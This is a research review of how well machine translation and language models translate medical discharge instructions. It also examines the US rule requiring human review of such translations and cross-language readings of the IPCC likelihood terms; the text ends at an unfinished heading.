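Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on 20 standardised instructions for children's conditions, in a study covered by Medical Xpress' *Machine translations similar to professionals for Spanish, Portuguese discharge instructions* (2024). Both systems performed about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, but in Haitian Creole the rate of potentially clinically significant errors was 33.3% for ChatGPT-4, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3%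 for the professionals.

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) added Microsoft Copilot and tested Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. The paper came out in April 2026, but the translations date from September 2024. An emergency physician wrote four short instructions based on real ones. A professional medical translator for each language then scored the translations without knowing which tool had produced them.

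On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The difference between ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate was clearest in Albanian, where they scored 3.75 and 3.19. Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful content in two of the four Albanian instructions and one of the four Portuguese ones. The translators found none in ChatGPT-4's output, but 12 short translations are too few to show that harmful errors are rare.

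Some errors in the Albanian translations involved ordinary words that have a special meaning in medicine. In the instructions about vaginal bleeding in pregnancy, Google Translate turned "dates" into appointments. Several other complaints concerned abbreviations. "PCP" (primary care physician) stayed in English or was translated in a way that did not make clear which doctor to call, so a patient told to see their PCP within two days might not know which doctor to see.

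### The Seattle comparison with professional translators

A machine's error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often professional translators make errors. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) measured both error rates on real instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital.

The researchers selected 34 discharge instructions issued between May 2023 and May 2024, covering a range of diagnoses and specialties. Most came from templates, and six were entirely free text. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural machine translation system, each translated all of them into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. The researchers then divided the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words.

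Two more translators per language scored the sections without knowing which version came from the machine. They rated fluency, adequacy, meaning and the severity of errors from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. The same person scored both versions of each instruction, so differences in strictness between scorers did not favour either version. A severity score of 1 meant that an error could harm the patient, 2 that it could impair care and 3 that it could delay care. The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as clinically impactful. When a scorer was unsure about an error's clinical effect, two paediatricians decided.

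| Language | Sections with impactful errors, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the machine and professional translations each had ten sections with such errors. These affected eight of the machine-translated instructions and four of the professionally translated ones, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. In the other three languages, machine translation was clearly worse on every measure. Only one of the 34 machine-translated Somali instructions had no clinically impactful error.

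Surprisingly, more than half of the professionally translated Chinese instructions also contained at least one impactful error. This is probably partly because professional translations are less safe than hospitals assume and partly because the scale is strict. Professionals working from the same English had a rate of 20% in Chinese, so the machine's 52% shouldn't be blamed entirely on the machine. Khoong and colleagues had no human translations to compare with, so nobody can adjust their figures in the same way.

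Martos and colleagues' examples of the most serious errors include one from a plan with a "Yellow Zone", a heading that asthma plans use for worsening symptoms. The English continued "I do not feel good" and then told the child which medicines would stop the symptoms worsening, listing the rescue medicines and the regular controller medicines underneath. The translation kept the condition, including the statement about feeling unwell, but omitted the medicines, so the family could recognise the situation but no longer knew what to do about it.

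The opposite happened in an instruction to call the cardiologist if the child was limping on the leg where a catheter had gone in. The instruction to call survived, but the word for "limping" was unintelligible, so the parents could not tell when to call. The scorers rated this error as likely to delay care. In a third example, a warning to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became a warning about a "test tube". The published examples omit the language and whether the machine or a professional made the error.

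Lower fluency may offer some protection. The Somali machine translations averaged 2.08 out of 5 for fluency, so a parent reading one would probably realise that something was wrong. The Chinese translations are more troubling because they scored 4.23 for adequacy (accuracy and completeness) but only 3.31 for meaning (substance and connotations). They apparently kept much of the content but did not convey the right message, as in the 2019 Chinese sentence about refills.

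The hospital considered a general language model, also from Microsoft, but its language staff preferred Azure's neural translator after trying two instructions per language. Its informatics leaders also worried that a language model might invent content. The results therefore apply specifically to Azure's translator. The team tried to improve the translator with the hospital's own translated documents, including 1,917 in Spanish, but this helped only in Vietnamese, and Microsoft did not offer the option for Somali. A US federal rule requires a qualified person to check such translations when accuracy is essential. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (2025) compares unedited translations with ones corrected by a professional.

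### Why the percentages do not line up

Results for Vietnamese differ widely. Martos and colleagues found clinically impactful errors in 41% of machine-translated sections, while Wu and colleagues found no potentially harmful translations from any of their three tools. Professional translators judged the output in both studies. Martos and colleagues used instructions that a Seattle hospital had issued, with a median length of 243 words, while Wu and colleagues used four short texts written for their study. The studies also used different translation systems and definitions of harm, so comparing their results can't show whether, or by how much, Vietnamese translation improved.

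Patients receive whole instructions, so the share of instructions with a harmful error is closer to the risk they face than the share of sentences with one. The instructions in the 2019 study averaged about six and a half sentences each. If harmful errors had fallen at random, the Chinese rate of 8% per sentence would have put at least one in about 40% of instructions, and the Spanish rate of 2% would have put at least one in about 14%. A hospital manager may find errors in 8% of sentences tolerable but errors affecting four patients in ten alarming, although both figures can describe the same translations.

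The source texts also vary in difficulty. Standardised leaflets lack most of the typos and abbreviations that caused errors when Google Translate was used on the emergency instructions. Taira and colleagues tested isolated phrases, so the system had little context but also could not attach a condition to the wrong instruction elsewhere in the document.

Even the ranking of systems depends on the measure. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, tested six systems on two invented consultation summaries, using three automatic scores of how closely each translation matched a professional one. Google Translate beat GPT-4o on all three scores for the longer summary in Arabic. Kong and colleagues found ChatGPT-4 generally more accurate, but both findings can be true because scores that count matching words penalise correct paraphrases.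 The professional Arabic translation had also started as a machine draft, which may have favoured systems with similar wording.

Across studies with different methods, Spanish results are consistently good, and Haitian Creole, Armenian and Somali results are much worse. This difference appears within individual studies, which used the same English text and the same judging rules for every language, so it doesn't depend on comparing percentages between papers.

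### Newer models

In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 100 real free-text instructions from the second half of 2024, after refining the prompt on earlier batches. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified interpreters gave the translations an average of 5.0 out of 5 (the best score) for both completeness and severity. One reviewer objected to one translation because it rendered "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*, which the team judged an acceptable regional choice.

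At the 2019 rate for Google Translate, 100 such instructions would have contained about 15 potentially harmful Spanish sentences. The reviewers of Claude's translations found none they considered unsafe. Some of the difference may come from the method, since these reviewers scored whole instructions rather than individual sentences. But a gap this large probably reflects real progress, at least in Spanish.

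*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest systems with published results, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, all from 2025. Each model translated 22 vaccine and cancer leaflets from English into eight languages and then back into English. A program called LaBSE converted the original and the back-translation into lists of numbers and scored how similar they were in meaning, from 0 to 1.

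All four models averaged above 0.92. Haitian Creole, the weak point in the 2024 study, scored 0.955, nearly the same as Spanish at 0.954. The results barely changed when a different model did the back-translation, so the models could not have inflated these scores much by correcting their own mistakes when translating back.

That is encouraging for general quality, but it is weak evidence about qualifiers. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may miss invented doses and reversals such as "take" for "do not take". One reversed sentence in a long leaflet leaves most of the text unchanged, so the similarity score may barely change. Professional translations, put through the same process, scored between 0.92 and 0.94, below the 0.987 of Claude Opus 4.5. This gap need not mean that Claude translates better, since a literal translation tends to come back closer to the original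 English even if a patient would find it harder to follow.

The researchers also compared the four models' translations with one another and found them very similar. They argue that a model making systematic errors would have differed from the rest. That reasoning holds for errors only one model makes, but systems can share a mistake. ChatGPT-4, Copilot and Google Translate all mistranslated the word "reassuring" in the same Albanian instructions about chest pain, so a check based on agreement could easily have missed the error.

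No bilingual clinician reviewed the four newer models' output, and the leaflets were polished public documents rather than notes typed at the end of a shift. The eight languages did not include Somali. Jue (2026), an emergency physician in Seattle, asked hospital translators to make sense of phrases that Google Translate and language models had translated into several local languages, without showing them the English. ChatGPT and Google Translate produced nonsensical phrases and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. The exercise was small and did not measure error rates, but it gives some reason to doubt that the Haitian Creole result extends to every language with little training data.

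### Where the hedges went uncounted

Nearly half of the 647 sentences in the 2019 study explained a diagnosis or a test result, where a clinician would write "this is probably viral". The researchers coded each sentence as accurate or inaccurate for its overall content. If Google Translate dropped "probably", a clinician could reasonably have marked the sentence accurate, since the diagnosis itself was translated correctly. If the clinician marked it inaccurate, the error would have counted toward the same total as a misnamed drug.

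The harm ratings would likely not have reflected the loss of "probably" either, because it hurts only patients whose diagnosis turns out to be wrong, and the return precautions elsewhere in the document may still protect them.

The mistranslated word "reassuring" is the closest thing to a hedge in any of these studies. In medicine, a reassuring test result makes a serious problem less likely without ruling it out. Translating the word as "normal" would make the patient too confident, while "calming" would only be odd. The Albanian translator marked the word as incorrect in all three systems' output, but Wu and colleagues did not report how the systems had translated it.

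Anyaegbuna and colleagues have put their English leaflets and all their translations online. A bilingual reader could therefore check how four recent models translated each "may" and "rarely" in the vaccine leaflets.

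## Human review of machine-translated medical text: the US rule and its evidence

Since July 2024, a US regulation has required most healthcare organisations to have a qualified human translator review their more important machine translations. The regulation implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes. About 28.5 million people in the United States have limited English, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026).

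Two experiments offer evidence on whether such review works. In one, physicians tried to spot harmful translations in a language they could not read. In the other, professional linguists corrected ChatGPT-4o's drafts. Both used discharge instructions written by people and measured accuracy and potential harm, but not changes to hedges.

### Whom the rule binds

The review requirement is paragraph (c)(3) of 45 CFR 92.201. The government's online edition of the regulation, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, lists three conditions. Any one of them triggers review:

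- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

The rule applies to "covered entities", which eCFR's *Definitions* defines as the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), bodies set up under the Act such as insurance exchanges, and anyone who receives federal financial assistance, including grants, loans and subsidies. According to the National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group, this definition covers virtually every organisation in the healthcare system. The rule probably wouldn't apply to a company that sells a health chatbot directly to the public and takes no federal money, but it would apply to a hospital that offered the same chatbot to its patients.

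The regulation defines machine translation as instant, automated, text-based translation without a qualified translator's help, so it covers translation by ChatGPT as well as by Google Translate. If a model answers a patient directly in Spanish, the human review requirement may not apply, and a translator would have no English original to compare with the answer.

A qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in both written languages and be able to translate "without changes, omissions, or additions". By that standard, leaving out "probably" or replacing it with "certainly" is an error. But the standard describes the translator's abilities, and the regulation does not say how to review a translation or which errors to look for, so a hospital could arguably comply with a review that checked drug names and numbers but missed a hedge.

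### A dose, a warning and a hedged diagnosis

In the invented fever advice, accuracy is essential for "take up to four tablets a day". It is just as essential for "come back if the fever lasts three days", because the patient relies on that sentence to decide when to seek care. The instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" would also meet the rule's third condition, since "hold" isn't meant literally.

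It is less clear whether "This is probably viral" requires review, because the sentence is short and not very technical. The better reading is that accuracy includes how sure the doctor was, since the patient may rely on that too, but an administrator might think that only "viral" has to be accurate. The question seldom matters for discharge instructions, because the diagnosis usually appears in the same document as doses and warnings that trigger review anyway. It would matter for a one-line message in a patient portal.

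HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to healthcare organisations that is not legally binding, explains the department's view of the rule. In an emergency, staff may use a machine translation first, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. When a text meets none of the conditions for human review, the organisation should warn patients that the translation may contain errors.

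The letter's description of those exempt texts joins the three conditions with "or", so a literal reader could conclude that a dose written in plain words needs no review. The regulation does require review in that case, because it requires review whenever accuracy is essential.

### Enforcement in 2026

The clause was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. On 1 June 2026, HHS announced it would keep enforcing the rest, including the ban on discrimination by national origin, which is the basis for the language requirements.

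It is uncertain how vigorously HHS will enforce these rules. In March 2025 President Trump made English the country's official language by executive order. According to KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (2025), the order applies to federal agencies and cannot override Section 1557, so hospitals must still translate discharge instructions. But KFF expected weaker enforcement because the Justice Department had narrowed its reading of Title VI, an older civil rights law, to cover only intentional discrimination. On 23 July 2026 HHS made a similar change to its own Title VI rules.

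The July announcement does not mention Section 1557, and compliance with the review clause depends on whether a qualified translator reviewed the text, regardless of intent. Still, officials who no longer act against unequal effects under one law may be less inclined to look for missing reviews under another.

The Justice Department has issued guidance telling federal agencies, including HHS, to use AI and machine translation to save money, according to Family Voices' *DOJ Language Access Guidance* (2025). As a covered entity, HHS must also pay qualified translators to review the more important translations.

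In September 2026, HHS reached an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department (HHS, 2026). HHS is evidently still acting on failures of communication. But this was a disability case, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to a hospital that handed out an unreviewed machine translation.

### Physicians checking Chinese they could not read

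The physician who wrote the instructions would be the cheapest reviewer, but most physicians can't read most of their patients' languages. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether two kinds of help could make up for that. The study is now dated because it used the Google Translate of its time and a 2021 program for scoring translations. Its physicians also would not count as qualified translators under the rule.

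The researchers took 28 sentences from six emergency discharge instructions written in San Francisco between 2016 and 2021, choosing many because they were likely to cause errors. They translated the sentences into Chinese with Google Translate, and three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation conveyed the meaning and how much clinical risk it carried. The physicians found 13 of the 28 translations inadequate and rated the risk of nine as moderate or worse.

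Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese then decided whether they would give each translated sentence to a patient, and said how confident they were. They did this first without help. When they saw the sentences again, 35 of them also saw Google Translate's translation of the Chinese back into English, and the other 30 saw a quality label. The label came from a program that compared the English with the Chinese and rated each translation as consistent with the source, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it.

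Mehandru and colleagues scored each physician by adding the stated confidence for every right decision, subtracting it for every wrong one, and averaging over the sentences. A physician who was always right and fully confident would score 100%, and one who guessed would average about zero. Quality labels raised the average for the group that saw them from 11.2 to 19.6, which is still low for decisions about a patient's medicines. Back-translation made almost no difference overall (7.9 before, 8.6 after).

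The ranking was reversed for the most dangerous errors. The table shows the share of physicians who made the right decision on each of five sentences.

| English source, shortened | Risk of the Chinese translation | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We believe this was due to" a fainting reflex | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Take Norco, an opioid, for pain, but do not drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
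| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin for pain | Mild | 31% | 23% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses for seven days | High | 94% | 53% |
| Resume two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

A back-translation shows the physician what has gone wrong. In the epilepsy sentence, Google Translate had garbled the diagnosis and turned "bridge", meaning a short temporary course, into part of a drug's name. A label can only flag a possible error, and the labels were often too favorable. Of the nine translations with moderate or worse risk, the program labeled two as consistent with the source and five more as keeping most of its meaning.

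The labels did better overall because they helped physicians accept sound translations. Back-translation adds its own errors, which can make a good translation look bad, and it sometimes hides the flaws in a bad one. The physicians had more confidence in the labels (2.6 out of 5) than in back-translation (1.6), although back-translation was far better at exposing the errors most likely to cause harm.

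The first sentence in the table is a hedged diagnosis, and 80% of the back-translation group correctly held it back. This is not a detection rate for lost hedges, because the bilingual physicians had judged the sentence as a whole, and the error could have been in how the fainting reflex was translated rather than in "we believe". If a translation did drop "we believe", a back-translation would give the physician a chance to notice, while a label for the whole sentence would not point to the missing words.

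### Linguists correcting ChatGPT-4o

The rule calls for a reviewer who reads both languages. The main evidence on this kind of review is *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, published in npj Digital Medicine in October 2025. It tested post-editing, in which a human translator corrects a machine-translated draft.

The researchers chose 20 free-text discharge instructions, averaging about 75 words, that physicians at Boston Children's Hospital had written in 2023. ChatGPT-4o translated each into six languages on 1 December 2024 using a simple prompt. One professional linguist then corrected the machine translation, while another translated the English from scratch.

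Twelve linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers rated the translations, with six to eight raters per language. They saw the English but did not know who or what had produced each translation. All scored meaning, severity and overall quality on five-point scales like those in the Seattle study. Only the linguists scored adequacy and fluency.

The table compares ratings with those of the professional translations, and gives the average time per text.

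| Language | ChatGPT-4o alone | Post-edited, overall quality | Minutes to post-edit | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Generally lower | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | Much lower | Higher | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | Similar | Higher | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | Generally lower | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | Much lower | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | Similar | Higher | 9.0 | 16.5 |

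In Armenian, ChatGPT-4o's translations averaged 2.4 for overall quality, the professional translations 3.6 and the post-edited ones 3.9. In Spanish, the post-edited translations scored 4.7 for adequacy and the professional ones 4.3. Across all six languages, raters preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%. So a translator who edits a machine draft can do at least as well as one who translates from scratch, in less than half the time.

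The paper's main scores pool the three groups of raters, so they don't show where linguists, clinicians and caregivers disagreed. The researchers suggest that linguists may care more about adequacy and fluency, while clinicians and caregivers may care more about clinical meaning, regardless of sentence structure. Individual raters did disagree. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, five languages scored between 0.50 and 0.61, and only Armenian scored higher, at 0.77. Perhaps raters agreed more about the Armenian drafts because they were obviously bad.

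Editing times did not follow the quality of the drafts. ChatGPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali, yet the Somali drafts took 3.9 minutes to correct and the Armenian ones 11.2. Spanish drafts, which were already about as good as a professional translation, took nine minutes. The corrected Somali also scored below the professional Somali for adequacy and fluency, although both scores were still high. The Somali linguist may just have been quick, but may also have fixed the obvious problems and missed subtler ones.

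A lost hedge should have lowered the score for meaning, but many other errors would have too, and the researchers did not score hedges separately. The study is good evidence that post-editing improves a translation as a whole, but it does not show whether the linguists restored missing hedges such as "probably."

People can also reverse a qualifier. For example, the paper quotes the rule's third condition as covering "non-technical" language, but the word in the regulation is "technical".

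### Waiting for a translator

Critics of strict review worry more about the wait for a reviewer, which can last days, than about the few minutes the review takes. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* notes that hospitals frequently provide written instructions only in English. Its editing times exclude queues and administration. If the work grows in proportion to length, post-editing the median Seattle instruction of 243 words would take about 23 minutes, and translating it from scratch about 55. A hospital with a translator on call could finish the post-editing before a patient leaves. A hospital that sends every document to an outside agency probably could not, and the study did not test how long patients at such a hospital would wait.

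Giving patients instructions in English does not satisfy the law either, because the section of the regulation that requires review also requires language assistance to be "accurate and timely". A hospital that gives a Somali speaker an English sheet because review would take two days may meet neither standard.

The harm to patients from waiting for translations is real but hard to measure. In a survey reported by KFF, 30% of adults with limited English had found it difficult to understand a health provider's instructions in the past three years, and 27% had trouble filling a prescription or understanding how to use it. The survey didn't measure how many had gone home with English paperwork, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from these waits.

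A strict rule also does not keep machine translation away from patients. In the 2023 experiment, 31% of the physicians said they used Google Translate for discharge instructions at least once a month. Many patients who receive an English sheet will presumably translate it with a phone app. The hospital then has no record of the translation and cannot correct it.

The value of review depends heavily on the language, but the rule doesn't distinguish between languages. HHS justified the requirement partly by research on older systems. When it proposed the clause, it concluded that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for actual use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. That conclusion no longer holds for Spanish, where reviewers of Claude Sonnet 3.5's translations found nothing they considered unsafe.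 For a Spanish speaker, an immediate machine translation is very likely better than a perfect translation that arrives days later. The conclusion still fits what Martos and colleagues found for Somali, where nearly every machine-translated instruction had clinically impactful errors.

HHS's emergency exception suggests a compromise in which the patient gets the machine translation at once and a translator checks it afterwards. HHS's example is an ambulance crew with no other way to communicate, so the exception would be hard to apply to an ordinary discharge. Late review also works better for some instructions than for others. If the patient gets the translation on Tuesday, a correction on Thursday is soon enough for a follow-up appointment next month, but not for an instruction to stop a kidney medicine that the patient has kept taking in the meantime.

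Kokorelias and colleagues would relax the requirement differently. They classify routine discharge instructions as moderate risk and would let a clinician or other staff member verify an AI translation, with a bilingual check "if feasible". Staff would also ask patients to repeat the instructions in their own words, which could catch a misunderstood dose if an interpreter is present. But the San Francisco results are a strong argument against relying on a clinician who can't read the translation, at least without a back-translation.

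### When the reviewer misses the hedge

A qualified translator could still approve a fluent sentence that has lost its hedge. The evidence on this is indirect and mixed. In the museum experiment, visitors highly proficient in Spanish noticed every type of error, and a qualified translator should be at least as proficient. But the museum's messages were short, and the visitors had no queue of texts to review. Professional translators in Seattle also left clinically impactful errors in a fifth of the Chinese sections, even though they worked from the English, without a fluent draft that might have made them less alert.

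A reviewer who reads the machine translation before the English original could easily miss a dropped "probably". Hospitals could reduce that risk by telling reviewers to check how each "probably", "up to" and "if" in the original was translated, and software could mark those words for them. This would probably add a minute or two to the review of a 75-word instruction.

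## The climate panel's likelihood scale in different languages

A reviewer who checks how "probably" was translated has to know which word in the other language is equally strong. For most advice, nobody has established this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has tried to do so by giving each of its hedges a numerical range and publishing its reports in six languages. The scale was translated by people rather than machines and concerns climate rather than health, but studies of it measure how probable readers think an event is after reading a hedge, which the medical studies did not.

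### Seven phrases and their ranges

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines seven likelihood phrases. The table shows them beside the official Chinese versions from the panel's 2007 report, with a word-for-word translation of each Chinese phrase.

| English phrase | Probability | Official Chinese | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
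| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 几乎确定 | almost certain |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 很可能 | very possible |
| Likely | 66–100% | 可能 | possible |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 或许可能 | perhaps possible |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 不可能 | impossible |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 很不可能 | very impossible |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 几乎不可能 | almost impossible |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". The guidance has a separate scale of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", that reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Authors can use it when they have no basis for a probability, and readers are not supposed to convert a confidence level into a probability.

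Thousands of scientists contribute to the climate panel's reports, and without a shared scale one chapter's "likely" could be another's "very likely". Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* describes the purpose of the system as consistency between chapters, working groups and reports. Using words instead of numbers also lets experts agree on a sentence when their figures would differ somewhat. NATO and the European Union's food safety agency have standard terms for probability too.

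People assume that everyone else understands "likely" as they do, a danger that Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) call an "illusion of communication" in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. Defining the word helps only if readers know the definition and use it.

### Readers in London and Jinan

*Lost in translation?* (Harris, Corner and colleagues, 2013) compared how British and Chinese readers understood the seven phrases. The first participants were first-year psychology students, 110 at University College London and 84 at Shandong Normal University. They saw the phrases one at a time, in random order, and estimated the probability an expert would most likely have in mind when using each phrase about a future event. Another 80 people in Hyde Park, London, and 105 in Quancheng Park in Jinan, Shandong, then did the same task. Nobody saw the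 official ranges or a sentence about the climate, so the answers show how people understood the phrases without that context.

The official Chinese translation of "unlikely" was wrong. It used 不可能 (*bù kěnéng*), the ordinary word for "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. Harris and colleagues had added a better translation, 不大可能 ("not very likely"), and used it in all their comparisons between the countries, so the differences they found don't come from this mistake.

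At the top of the scale, the Chinese readers took the phrases to be much weaker than the panel intended. The median (middle) answer for "virtually certain" was 86.5% among the students and 80% in the park. For "very likely" it was 70% in both groups, and for "likely" it was 50% in both, the same as for "about as likely as not". "Likely" is a problem because its translation, 可能 (*kěnéng*), covers everything from "possible" to "probable". In a 1999 study that Harris and colleagues cite, Chinese speakers used it for probabilities between 20% and 95%.

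British readers also placed the phrases closer to 50%, but less so than Chinese readers. For all phrases except "about as likely as not", the London students' answers were on average 32 points away from 50%, compared with 20 for the Jinan students. Among park visitors, the distances were 24 and 19 points, although the British visitors' answers were closer to 50% for the two lowest phrases. The researchers overheard one person in Hyde Park choosing a high number for "exceptionally unlikely" because "exceptionally" sounded positive.

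English speakers did not follow the scale well either. Only two of the 110 London students placed all seven phrases within the official ranges, and none of the Jinan students did. Just 37% of the London students put the phrases in the intended order, compared with 6% in Jinan.

Suppose a translator uses 可能 for "probably" in "this is probably viral". If the doctor meant 70% and the patient reads 可能 as the typical participant in Jinan did, the patient will understand 50%, even though the translation keeps the hedge and a dictionary would support the word choice. This example extrapolates from people's judgments of the phrase on its own, but a reviewer who only checked that the translation contained a hedge would miss this kind of change.

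### "Impossible" in the 2021 report

*气候变化2021* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), the Chinese edition of the panel's summary for policymakers, still used the wrong phrase eight years after Harris and colleagues published their correction. A footnote defines 不可能 ("impossible") as a probability of 0–33%. The scale also still defines "almost impossible" as a probability of at most 1%, so adding "almost" lowers the stated probability.

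In one of the summary's more important statements, the Chinese text describes warming above 2°C as 不可能 in a scenario with low greenhouse gas emissions. By the panel's definition, the chance could be as high as one in three, but a reader who takes the Chinese literally, as "impossible", would conclude that the scenario guarantees staying below 2°C. A table just above the statement contradicts that reading, because it gives a "very likely" range of 1.3 to 2.4°C for the end of the century in the same scenario. The summary also prints its likelihood terms in italics, which may prompt a careful reader to check the footnote.

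Elsewhere the translation probably errs in the other direction. The summary uses 可能 for the finding that average rainfall over land has increased since 1950. On the panel's scale, the term means a probability of at least 66%, but in everyday Chinese the sentence can mean merely that rainfall *may* have increased. So the scale can make a low probability sound like zero and a high one sound like a guess. The average shift in certainty across the whole document could be near zero, because the two errors would partly cancel.

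### Twenty-five samples in 17 languages

Harris and colleagues studied two cities. Budescu, Por and colleagues collected 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives the total as almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they estimated the probability that the IPCC authors intended, with a lower and an upper bound.

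In every sample, readers placed the statements closer to 50% than the IPCC did. The American magazine Mother Jones gave figures from Budescu's research in *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), without specifying which study they came from. Members of the public put "very likely" at 62% on average and "very unlikely" at 41%. The official ranges are at least 80 points apart, but the readers' averages differed by only 21.

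The researchers also tested whether printing the numerical range beside each phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", would help. They randomly assigned participants to see the sentences either with these ranges added or as the IPCC prints them, with the table of definitions available. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that 40% of answers matched the official meaning when the ranges were added, compared with 27% when they were not. The gain was largest for the extreme phrases. In Budescu's breakdown, the share of matching answers roughly doubled, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to about 38% for "very likely". Participants who saw the added ranges also distinguished the phrases better and gave narrower estimates of what each meant.

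The most useful result for translation is that the numbers made readers of different languages interpret the terms more similarly. The translated words stayed the same, so readers presumably relied less on the word once they had the figure.

A table of definitions on its own helps much less. In the 2009 experiment, with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, one group had no definitions and another could open the official table at any time. Budescu, Broomell and Por counted an answer as consistent only if the reader's whole range fell within the official one. By that strict test, 6% of answers for the four main phrases were consistent without the table and 13.5% with it. Some test sentences were also hard to follow, such as one that described it as "unlikely" that there had "not been significant" warming, so double negatives may have caused part of the confusion.

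### How the panel responded

Two Indian IPCC authors disagreed about the 2014 proposal when SciDev.Net asked them. Shreekant Gupta, who had coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, said that the panel should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing descriptions and none had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, because people with an illusion of communication believe they have understood and so don't object.

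A later survey suggests that report authors don't always interpret the scale as the guidance defines it either. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked experts working on the panel's sixth round of reports what probability ranges they would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely". Their answers only partly agreed with the guidance, although most had said they were familiar with it.

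The panel may still change the scale in its next reports. Replacing 不可能 ("impossible") with 不大可能 ("unlikely") would add one character. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), countries agreed in early December to fund the panel's work through 2027 but have not settled when the next reports will appear.

### Translation, readers and context

A patient can misread a translated hedge because the new word is stronger or weaker than the original, because speakers of the same language disagree about what the word means, or because what the sentence is about affects how the patient interprets it. A better translation fixes only the first problem, so it matters how much each one contributes.

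The Chinese version of "unlikely" is the clearest translation error. The students read 不可能 correctly when they gave it zero, and a better phrase was available. The cause is less certain for 可能. Harris and colleagues say that their design can't separate differences in translation from differences in culture, and the same 1999 study found that Chinese speakers produced fewer expressions of probability than English speakers did. Chinese may have no word that most people reliably place above 66%.

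Disagreement within a language can be larger than the gap between languages. Averaged over the seven phrases, the middle half of the Jinan students' answers covered about 26 percentage points, compared with 13 in London. The two groups' average distance from 50% differed by only about 12 points. Because the Jinan students disagreed this much with each other, no choice of word will give all of them the same impression.

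Context affects how people interpret a likelihood phrase even without translation. Earlier experiments reviewed by Harris and colleagues found that people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is very bad, and that their answers also depend on how common the event is. One of those studies compared "rarely occurring headaches" with "rarely occurring blindness". Kause and colleagues found that IPCC authors gave wider ranges for a phrase in a report sentence than for the phrase alone. But Budescu, Broomell and Por found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, perhaps because all the sentences were about the climate.

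This matters for medical translation because a change elsewhere in the sentence could alter the hedge's effect. If a translator turned "a growth is unlikely" into "a tumour is unlikely", the hedge would be the same, but the patient might well think the danger was more likely. Comparing only the words for "unlikely" in the two languages would not reveal this.

### Would numbers help a patient?

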